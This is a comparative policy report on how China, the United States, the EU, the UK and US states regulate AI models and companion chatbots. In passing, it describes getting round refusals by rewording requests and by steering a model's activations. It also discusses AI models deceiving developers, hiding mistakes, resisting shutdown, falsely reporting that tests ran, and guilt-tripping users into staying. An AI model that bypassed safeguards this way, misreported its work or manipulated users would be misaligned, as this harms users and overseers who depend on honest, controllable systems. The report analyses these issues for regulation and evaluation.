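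In a newer experiment that better isolates the political element, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same requests but changed the setting to China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. A second experiment varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people to organise, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Refusals depended more on organising than on opinion, and the models resisted helping with even peaceful rallies in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors removed posts that could bring people onto the streets more often than they removed criticism.

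Training data is a rival explanation, because a model that learns from a censored internet may repeat official positions without anyone instructing it to. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in a widely used open dataset, and noted that the effects of China's information controls may extend to models built elsewhere. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* similarly found signs of censorship bias in every model it covered. Pan and Xu found that models refused more in Chinese than in English, as this explanation predicts, but the gap between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Both causes probably contribute. Liu and colleagues' design cannot separate them either, because data about protests in China may differ from data about protests in France.

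Refusal rates alone also miss many evasive or one-sided answers. Chinese models often change the subject, leave out key facts or repeat the government's account, as examples in *Refusal Steering* (2025) show. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot answer" will count these as normal replies. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models shifted towards deflection when the prompts were in Chinese. Deflection is close to what a model must do to pass the official exam, which requires it to answer questions about China's political system without saying anything on the list of risks.

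A high refusal rate can also give a false impression of caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and requests involving claims critical of China, of the kind found in mainstream Western reporting. For ten models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent). Political censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories. The 95 percent refusal threshold in GB/T 45654 is similarly ambiguous. Terrorism and criticism of the state fall in the same category, so a model could reach the threshold by recognising harm or by avoiding certain subjects.

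### Rewording and other adversarial prompts

The written test consists of questions and answers. Bit Wise points out that the 2024 draft did not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model, and the final assessment method does not include it either. The question banks must contain questions that invite illegal content, but an assessor who asks each one only once, in plain words, learns little about how the model would respond to a user who tries ten versions. A user might, for instance, present a banned question as academic research or split it into harmless-looking parts.

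Liu and colleagues reworded requests without changing their meaning and found that the models that refused most often at first were not the hardest to get around. Ranking models by the official refusal score could therefore put a model that is easier to get around above one that is harder.

A model trained to refuse a question usually still has the knowledge to answer it. In *Refusal Steering*, researchers altered the internal activity of a Chinese model, Qwen3-Next-80B, to suppress its refusals. The model then gave a balanced answer to a question it had previously refused, about young Chinese people's views of their political system. Anyone who can download a model's weights can attempt something similar, and China's tests do not check for this.

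Companies partly make up for these weaknesses after release. Under GB/T 45654 they must monitor what users type, employ staff to watch the service and fix the safety problems they find. Some chatbots close a conversation after refusing a request, which makes it harder to keep trying. These measures are part of the company's own service, so a downloaded copy of the model does not include them.

### Whether the exam could test alignment

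The main objection to the Chinese approach is that it examines content and provides almost no information about what a model tends to do. The listed risk closest to deception is "false and harmful information", but an assessor who reads a single answer can only judge whether it is false. To identify deception, the assessor also needs to know what evidence the model had and whether it had something to gain by misleading anyone. That requires a task with a goal, a record of the model's actions and usually more than one exchange.

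The exam may even encourage a mild form of the problem, because a provider has to train its model to answer questions on sensitive history while leaving out things the model has learned. Liu and colleagues found that models could tell political criticism from attempts to organise people even where they refused both, so their refusals did not show all the distinctions they could make. A model trained to leave things out is not deceiving its developer, who wants the omission. By the usual definition of alignment, it is aligned with its developer's intentions but not with those of a user who wanted a full answer. It is not known whether this training also leads models to leave things out on other subjects, and none of these studies tested it.

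China already has the rules and powers that a test of alignment would need. Companies must assess models before release, and officials can access the models and delay a launch until the company retrains. The tests apply to the model's own output as well as the finished product, and providers must repeat them after important updates. Few governments have anything comparable in operation. Bit Wise argued in 2024 that a licensing system built for content could become a strong tool against the risks of more advanced AI. The regulator might not need a new law, because the Interim Measures refer to security assessments in general terms, and TC260 could add new methods to the appendix.

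The committee also knows what to look for, because its governance framework already describes alignment failures. A test for these failures would need a pass mark much higher than 90 percent, since a model that hid its mistakes in one task out of ten would be useless for serious work.

This reply is convincing about the institutions, but it does not justify the present exam. Officials who have spent three years judging political answers may lack the skills to examine an agent's behaviour, and a company can rehearse for a propensity test just as it can for a list of questions.

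## US federal guidance and conditions of purchase

US federal agencies try to influence generative AI mainly by publishing voluntary guidance and by setting conditions for companies that want federal contracts.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST, the federal standards institute, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides an organisation's work on risk into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers a system's setting and likely effects, "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers the response to the test results. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2024), the profile numbered AI 600-1, applies this structure to generative AI.

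The profile starts with twelve risks, including breaches of privacy, harmful bias, help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's word for false statements that a model presents with confidence. Another is "human-AI configuration", which includes people relying too heavily on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it. The profile then gives tables of suggested actions, each with a code and a list of the risks it addresses.

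NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence in 2024 and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. None of its twelve risk definitions covers a model that deceives its developer or resists correction, behaviour that China's TC260 now lists among failures that people in the industry have reported. A few of NIST's suggested actions would still help people stay in control, such as setting protocols for deactivating a system and planning how to halt the development of one that poses unacceptable risk.

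The wording of the actions leaves almost everything to the organisation. Before approving a release, it should "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria", but it chooses the thresholds, so 60 percent would be as acceptable as 99. Its systems should undergo "regular adversarial testing", which could arguably be one employee trying to trick the model for an afternoon each year. On human-AI interaction, NIST advises organisations to "consider disclosing use of GAI [generative AI] to end users in relevant contexts", so a company that considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the advice.

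No developer can fail actions like these, and no assessor checks them, but they are a useful checklist for a company that doesn't know where to start. Federal guidance can have more influence when a supervisor applies it. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including their human-in-the-loop controls (arrangements that keep a person involved in decisions). Banks have reason to take the framework seriously because an examiner may ask about it. However, it covers how banks use AI, so it puts little direct pressure on the companies that build the models.

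The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). These subjects overlap with three of the profile's twelve risks: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, found no new version by late March 2026. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still offered version 1.0, with a notice that a revision was under way, and listed the July 2024 edition of the profile.

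Newer federal guidance is also voluntary, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), in which NIST, NSA and CISA give ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. "Super Intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered agencies to use for AI.

### The two principles for models that agencies buy

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in the images it generated.

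Agencies may buy only large language models that developers have built in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

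The second principle has a large exception. A vendor may meet its duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), specifications or evaluations. A developer that openly instructs a model to favour one side could therefore argue that it had complied, although the model would still have to be "neutral".

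Truth-seeking is more closely related to alignment than neutrality is, and it applies beyond politics. If an employee asks a coding agent whether it ran the tests, and it falsely says that it did, the answer breaches the principle as written. The federal conditions would therefore cover a kind of dishonesty that China's content exam misses. But an agency would have to notice the lie, and most of the evidence the government suggests collecting concerns bias and accuracy in answers.

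### Disclosure, contract terms and the remedy

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to put terms on the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should amend existing contracts before they use an option to extend them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

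An agency must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources that help people use the product, and a way to send feedback about violations, which can be a general email inbox. It may also request bias test results and details of system prompts, content filters and training that took place abroad. The agency must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, but it could decide that the four required items are enough without seeing any test of political bias.

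Many agencies buy models through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what they can learn about a model then depends on how willing its original developer is to cooperate. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

A vendor that breaches the principles has a reasonable period to correct the problem. If it refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and under the order the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. Vought also advises agencies to label the relevant terms as "material" to payment. This could expose vendors to penalties under the False Claims Act, which applies to contractors that knowingly deceive the government about something material to payment.

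The conditions cover the product the agency buys, so a company could give its federal version a different system prompt and leave its public chatbot unchanged.

### Minimum practices for high-impact uses

M-26-04 concerns the model, whereas an earlier memorandum, M-25-21, concerns what an agency does with it. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Examples include deciding who receives a benefit, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had adopted these practices:

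| Practice | What the agency must do | What the memorandum leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes; without access to the model, query it and study the output | Number of tests and pass mark |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, effects on rights and costs; obtain an independent review and a signature from the official who accepts the risk | How much risk is acceptable; the reviewer can work for the same agency |
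| Monitoring | Look for harmful changes in performance or security | How often; applies "where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | Frequency and content |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe where practicable | What counts as suitable |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When an appeal is appropriate |
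| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | When and how |

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes such memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that convert broad principles into structures and procedures. M-25-21 fits this description well. It requires an official to sign for the risk, so an inspector can later find out who accepted it. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This consequence is stronger than any attached to NIST's guidance, and it directly limits how far an agency can use AI without human oversight.

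Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days of granting it, review it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary. The summaries give outsiders some chance to notice an agency that grants too many waivers.

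M-25-21 also encourages agencies to check that developers have not trained a model on the test data. China's standard has no equivalent rule for its question banks. Agencies test whether the AI works well enough for the job, but M-25-21 does not require them to test whether it tends to hide mistakes or resist shutdown.

### A worked example: a chatbot that slants its answers

Suppose the Department of Labor buys a chatbot to help its staff prepare briefings. An analyst asks it for the best case for raising the minimum wage and gets a full page. She then asks for the best case against raising it, but the chatbot refuses, and she reports the refusal.

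One refusal proves little, since a model can answer the same request differently on different days. The department could write 500 pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same questions. If the chatbot refused 25 requests from one side (5 percent) and 60 from the other (12 percent), the gap would be about four times the standard error expected if the true refusal rates were equal, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

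The department then has to rule out its own settings as the cause. It may have told the chatbot to avoid political advocacy, and that instruction may work unevenly. If the gap remains without the instruction, the department can ask the vendor for the system prompt and training guidelines. An instruction there to favour one side would be strong evidence of a breach. If there is no such instruction, the vendor could argue that the slant came from the training data and that nobody "intentionally" built it in. The department could reply that the principle also requires a model to be neutral, and that this requirement doesn't mention intent.

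A breach of truth-seeking is easier to show. If the analyst asks whether past increases reduced employment, and the chatbot gives an unqualified "no" even though studies disagree, the department can compare the answer with those studies.

The department decides whether to act, and in practice the contracting officer who manages the purchase does this on its behalf. The vendor might change the system prompt, and the department could then rerun the 500 pairs. If the department instead terminated the contract, the vendor could appeal under ordinary procurement law, and a judge might have to decide what "neutral" meant in that contract. The analyst cannot sue under the order, because it gives private parties no enforceable rights.

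M-25-21's minimum practices probably don't apply if the chatbot only drafts briefings. They would apply if the department used the chatbot's answers as a principal basis for deciding workers' claims, and the testing they require before deployment might then have exposed the slant earlier.

### Whether neutrality can be measured

The main objection to the neutrality principle is that people do not agree on a neutral position from which to measure slant. The midpoint between the two main American parties moves over time, and on some questions the evidence supports one party much more than the other. A model that gave both sides equal space on such a question might look neutral but fail the test of truth-seeking.

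Trump's order adds to the difficulty by naming DEI as an example of an ideological dogma and defining it to include incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into AI. A cautious vendor might worry about a model that accurately summarised research on either subject. Vought's version of the principle leaves out the reference to DEI, which makes it more even-handed but also less specific.

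Paired requests avoid part of the problem, because a tester can check whether a model treats two sides alike without knowing which side is right. Vought lists prompt pairs as one way for vendors to test for bias, and Liu and colleagues used a related method in their experiment on Chinese models. The method works best where both requests are reasonable. A model should not argue equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, so someone still has to choose the pairs, and that choice affects the score. A large gap between how a model treats the two sides on a fair set of questions is good evidence of a slant, but a small gap doesn't show that the model is neutral on everything.

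Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a practical weakness because a vendor can choose questions on which its model does well, or train the model on them. NIST has since launched a platform that could partly solve this problem. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the platform grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Vendors would find it much harder to prepare for a federal neutrality test if they had never seen the questions.

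### Judgement by the buyer and numerical pass marks

China's 90 percent pass mark applies to a pre-release test with a set number of questions. The US government instead collects documents before purchase and relies largely on complaints afterwards. M-26-04 sets no score, so an American vendor cannot calculate whether it has met the standard the way a Chinese provider can, although Chinese officials may later demand more than the written standard. Two US agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a vendor that wants to keep its contracts might adjust the model to give the answers it thinks officials want.

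Numerical limits would make the decision easier to predict and challenge, but the dispute over values would remain because someone in government would still choose the questions. An agency's contract could require that refusal rates on 500 paired requests differ by no more than five percentage points. A model with a true refusal rate of 10 percent on each side would exceed that limit by chance in fewer than 1 percent of tests. M-26-04 contains no such figure, possibly because the order discourages "over-prescription" and tells the budget office to give vendors latitude.

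Failing to meet the requirements can delay a service's public launch in China. In the United States, a company that fails can lose a federal contract but still sell the same model to everyone else.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

States have gone further than the federal government in imposing direct duties on frontier developers, and Trump has tried to stop them. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes the order's criticism of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which Trump argued is especially hard on start-ups. It also predicts that states will contest the order.

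An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A federal statute, or a valid regulation made under one, overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and a court can strike down a state law that it finds unconstitutional. The order did not stop Illinois from passing its law on frontier developers in July 2026, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

The optional disclosures in M-26-04 include changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, whether to pass China's content exam or to meet California's requirements. Disclosure alone doesn't penalise a vendor, but an agency could use the information to ask whether a state requirement had made the model less neutral.

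If the campaign succeeded and Congress passed no replacement, frontier developers would face only voluntary guidance and contract terms on most subjects the state laws cover. NIST can suggest that a company plan how to halt a dangerous system, but it cannot penalise a company for having no plan.

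## Rules on how chatbots treat their users

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or relative and keep the relationship going for weeks or months. Their developers usually earn more when people stay longer, so a bot that makes users feel guilty about leaving can be good for the company and bad for the user. China, the EU, California and New York now have binding rules on how such products treat people, and England has detailed guidance for products that schools buy.

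The rules differ most in hard cases. In one hypothetical case, a lonely 15-year-old spends eight until eleven one evening talking to a companion bot that plays her boyfriend. When she says goodbye at half past ten, the bot begs her to stay. Just before eleven, she writes that she doesn't want to live.

### China: dependence, minors and labels

China has the most detailed rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the internet regulator and four other government bodies published interim measures for human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

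The measures apply to public services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the December 2025 draft might cover only companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, work assistants and education unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot that a teenager treats as a friend is still a borderline case.

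The Cyberspace Administration of China forbids providers to pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions or make it a goal of the service to addict users or replace social contact. They must tell users that they are talking to AI, repeat this in a pop-up if someone shows signs of dependence, and remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly.

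Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with options such as time limits. If any user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must offer help and contact the person's guardian or emergency contact.

Some of these duties are easy to test. An assessor can keep a conversation going for just over two hours and see whether the reminder appears, or say goodbye in 200 different ways and count how often the chatbot stops. Excessive pandering is harder to test because the measures don't define a threshold, but an inspector could still look at the company's own targets. If a team trained its model to maximise session length, the company would struggle to deny that it had made dependence a goal.

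Providers must assess their services before launch, after major changes, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the service identifies users in extreme distress and how long people use it, but has no pass mark like those in GB/T 45654.

The provider is liable for breaches, and app stores must act against apps that violate the rules. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a breach harms someone's life or health, so the power to suspend a service probably matters more. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI platforms, had recently announced they were suspending their agent features, possibly to avoid problems with the new rules.

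The draft banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives (Mayer Brown, 2026), but the final text requires only guidance, risk warnings and help for older users. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) argued that the regulator defines vulnerable groups too simply and should take mental state into account. Under the final measures, a depressed adult gets extra protection only after showing dependence or severe distress.

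GB/T 45654 covers a wider range of services but requires less. If a service is suitable for minors, the standard requires the provider to let guardians limit its use, actively display beneficial content, and not offer paid services that minors lack the legal capacity to buy. If the service is unsuitable, the provider must take steps to prevent minors from using it.

A separate standard, GB 45438-2025, covers the labelling of AI-generated content and has been mandatory since September 2025. It requires a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A picture generated and sent by a companion chatbot would need both. The characters in the visible label must be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shorter side, so an assessor can check their size by measuring them.

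### The European Union: disclosure and manipulation

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain what this involves:

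- One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions, or calling the bot an "assistant", is not.
- Periodic reminders are probably necessary for children and for companion bots. The Commission doesn't say how often.
- The system must disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it.
- An agent that contacts other people must also disclose whom it is acting for.

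Providers can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It also rules out the exception where children or other vulnerable people may use the system and find it less obvious that they are interacting with AI.

An assessor can check the first notice by opening the app. The duty to answer honestly needs a behavioural test, because a bot may claim to be human during a romantic role-play. The assessor could ask 500 versions of "Are you real?" at different points in long conversations and count the false answers.

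Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that use a system professionally (deployers) must visibly label deepfakes, but a person who makes one for purely personal use has no such duty. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the transparency rules.

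A chatbot can comply with all of these rules and still manipulate its user. Article 5 addresses this by banning AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a provider can't escape them just by showing that it was unintended.

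The harm test makes Article 5 hard to apply to ordinary companion bots. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that every case needs its own assessment. One late night would probably not count as significant harm. A suicide attempt clearly would, but an authority would have to link it to the bot's conduct. Internal experiments showing that a company knew its guilt-inducing messages kept children online would be much better evidence than a single transcript.

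Providers are liable for the notice and the machine-readable marks, while Article 5 covers both suppliers and users of banned systems. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum for Article 5 as €35 million or 7 percent.

### The United Kingdom: products for schools

The Department for Education updated its product safety standards in January 2026, adding sections on pupils' thinking, emotional development, mental health and manipulation. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* describes safeguards that developers "must meet", but the new sections mostly use "should" and "we expect". As with the older sections, the pressure on suppliers to comply comes from buyers.

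The department says products should not flatter pupils, mislead them, express unjustified confidence or use guilt to motivate them. They should avoid phrases such as "I think" outside clearly marked role-play, and should not change how they respond when a pupil tries to leave. They should have default time limits, including one that pupils can't bypass. If a product detects distress, it should direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

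The section on thinking is one of the clearest attempts to require that AI products be designed to strengthen people's abilities. Products should start with hints and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". They should also record when pupils rely on the system to think for them. An assessor could pose as a pupil, ask for help with 100 problems and count how often the product gives a full answer before a genuine attempt. The assessor should also enter nonsense as a first attempt, because a product that accepts any input would teach pupils that they can get the solution without trying.

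The department counts pasting text into an answer box as a sign that a pupil has handed the work to AI. This could wrongly flag pupils who write their own drafts in another program.

The standards don't cover a companion app that a teenager uses at home, though the Online Safety Act might. The Department for Education describes the Act as regulating generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. On that description, a bot that only talks privately to one user and never searches the web falls outside the Act. Services within its scope must assess risks to children and use highly effective age checks to prevent them from encountering content that encourages suicide.

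### California and New York

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the bot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this regardless, and remind the user at least every three hours that the bot is not human and that they should take a break.

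Operators must also have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. California's *CA SB243* requires them to publish details of the procedure online. The law firm ZwillGen points out that operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, so a simple list of keywords is unlikely to be enough. Operators will also have to tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

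The duties to minors depend on what the operator "knows", which may give companies a reason not to ask users their age. The operator is liable, and users can sue. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) advised that companies may want to disclose that a chatbot is AI even when many users would realise it, because the law gives no guidance on how to apply the reasonable-person test.

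The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), as amended that July, would have required reasonable steps to prevent emotionally manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, and reminders every three hours for all users. Legislators removed the first requirement and limited the second to users known to be minors, so the enacted law has no general rule against chatbots that pressure users to stay.

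New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. Operators must do so at the start of an interaction, but need not give this opening notice more than once a day. In long interactions, they must repeat the reminder at least every three hours. They also need a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state attorney general enforces the law.

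### The same evening in four places

| Moment | China | EU | UK | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She opens the app | No virtual boyfriend for a minor; minor mode | Notice that the bot is AI | At home, no duty under the school standards | Notice in New York; in California if the operator knows her age or a reasonable person would be misled |
| Two hours pass | Reminder of the time | Periodic reminders probably necessary | School products only: break prompts and a hard limit | No duty yet |
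| She says goodbye and the bot begs her to stay | Service must stop | Illegal only if it meets Article 5's tests | School products should not do this | No specific duty |
| Three hours pass | Next reminder due at four hours | No fixed interval | School product may already have ended the session | Reminder due; in California only if the operator knows her age |
| She writes that she doesn't want to live | Offer help; contact a guardian or emergency contact | No specific duty in Articles 5 or 50 | School products should direct her to human help | Refer her to a crisis service |

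The Chinese rules would prevent this conversation if they worked perfectly. In practice, the girl could claim to be 19, and the provider would have to detect the lie while protecting her privacy. California's reminder, due after three hours, would appear only as she was ending the conversation. England's rules would protect her much more when she used a school's AI maths tutor than when she talked to the bot playing her boyfriend.

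### Evidence on dependence, reminders and crisis responses

Surveys suggest that a minority of young people rely heavily on AI. Xinhua reported on a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a study in which 45.8 percent of Chinese university students had used chatbots in the past month, and users had significantly higher levels of depression than non-users. Unhappy people may seek out chatbots, so neither result shows that chatbots caused these problems.

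In a four-week experiment with 981 people, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). People who used the chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so the experiment can't show that a time limit would have helped them.

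There is better evidence for rules about goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or fear of missing out. In separate experiments with adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so companion apps can work without them. China's rule on leaving addresses the tactics directly, unlike a banner about AI.

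None of these studies tested a timed reminder. The girl in the example already knows that her boyfriend is software, so telling her again may do little. A reminder to stop might help more, at least if it interrupts the conversation. Companies could test this by randomly assigning users to reminders after one, two or three hours, or to none, and comparing their sleep, mood and chatbot use several weeks later.

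In a 2025 study, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues put each of 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The chatbots handled the clearest questions fairly well, and none directly answered those that clinicians had rated as very high risk, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. The study tested only single questions, on models that are now old. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which companion bots encourage.

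Detection also produces many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a serious risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations it would catch 900 real cases and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of its alerts would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable in California, where an alert leads the chatbot to give the user a hotline number. In China a wrong alert could lead to a call to someone's parents, and a teenager who expects such a call may stop confiding in anyone.

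The referral counts that California collects will be hard to interpret for a similar reason. A rise could mean more distress, better detection or more false alarms. Regulators would learn more from testing chatbots on realistic conversations, some with warning signs and some without, and counting missed signs and false alarms.

### Engagement and the model's tendencies

Most AI safety rules concern what a model might do to the public. The rules on companion chatbots are among the few binding rules against a model that pursues engagement at its user's expense, which is an alignment problem. A model trained on signals such as session length or return visits could learn to make people feel guilty about leaving, even if no one at the company wanted that. If the company did want it, the model would be doing what its developer intended but would still be badly misaligned with its user.

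The main objection is that the rules regulate the interface but not the model's tendencies. A company can add a banner, a timer and a hotline message without retraining the model, so a user who closes the pop-up returns to the same bot. A better-behaved bot would not give that user friends, however, and Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should do more to support people who seek comfort from AI.

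The objection about interfaces is largely right about the California and New York rules and the basic notice in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. It is weaker against Article 5 and China's bans on inducing dependence and obstructing exit, because these apply to what the system does to people. The English standards on flattery and misleading answers also concern the model's conduct but are not binding. Providers of the most capable models have separate EU duties to address harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

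Regulators could test how often a model itself resists when a user tries to leave by running 1,000 simulated conversations without the app's banners and timers. China could add this test to its existing exam. But a model trained to pass might keep people talking in subtler ways, such as ending every reply with a question or an unfinished story. To detect this, a regulator could ask real users at the start how long they want to talk and compare their answers with how long they stay.

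## EU risk assessment for the most capable models

The rules on companion chatbots apply mostly to finished products. The EU also regulates the general-purpose models those products are built on, and it requires providers of the most capable models to assess whether those models could cause large-scale harm. The assessment covers loss of control as well as misuse, so it comes closer to testing alignment than China's content exam or the US purchasing conditions do.

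### Which models count and what Article 55 demands

A model can fall under these duties in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days. The second is by designation from the European Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

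This figure is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to capability and doesn't measure a model's tendencies. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

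Article 55 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives these providers four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article doesn't specify particular tests or set a limit on acceptable risk. Most of that detail is in the Code's safety and security chapter.

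Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards. Two early commentaries, CSET (2025) and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), said that companies would gain this presumption by following the Code, but under the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission could still reject the argument.

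### Identifying and analysing the risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a cycle that a provider must complete before it puts a model on the EU market. The provider identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, reduces them and starts again. The provider describes its general method in a document called a Framework and its findings on each model in a Model Report. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

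Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
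- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

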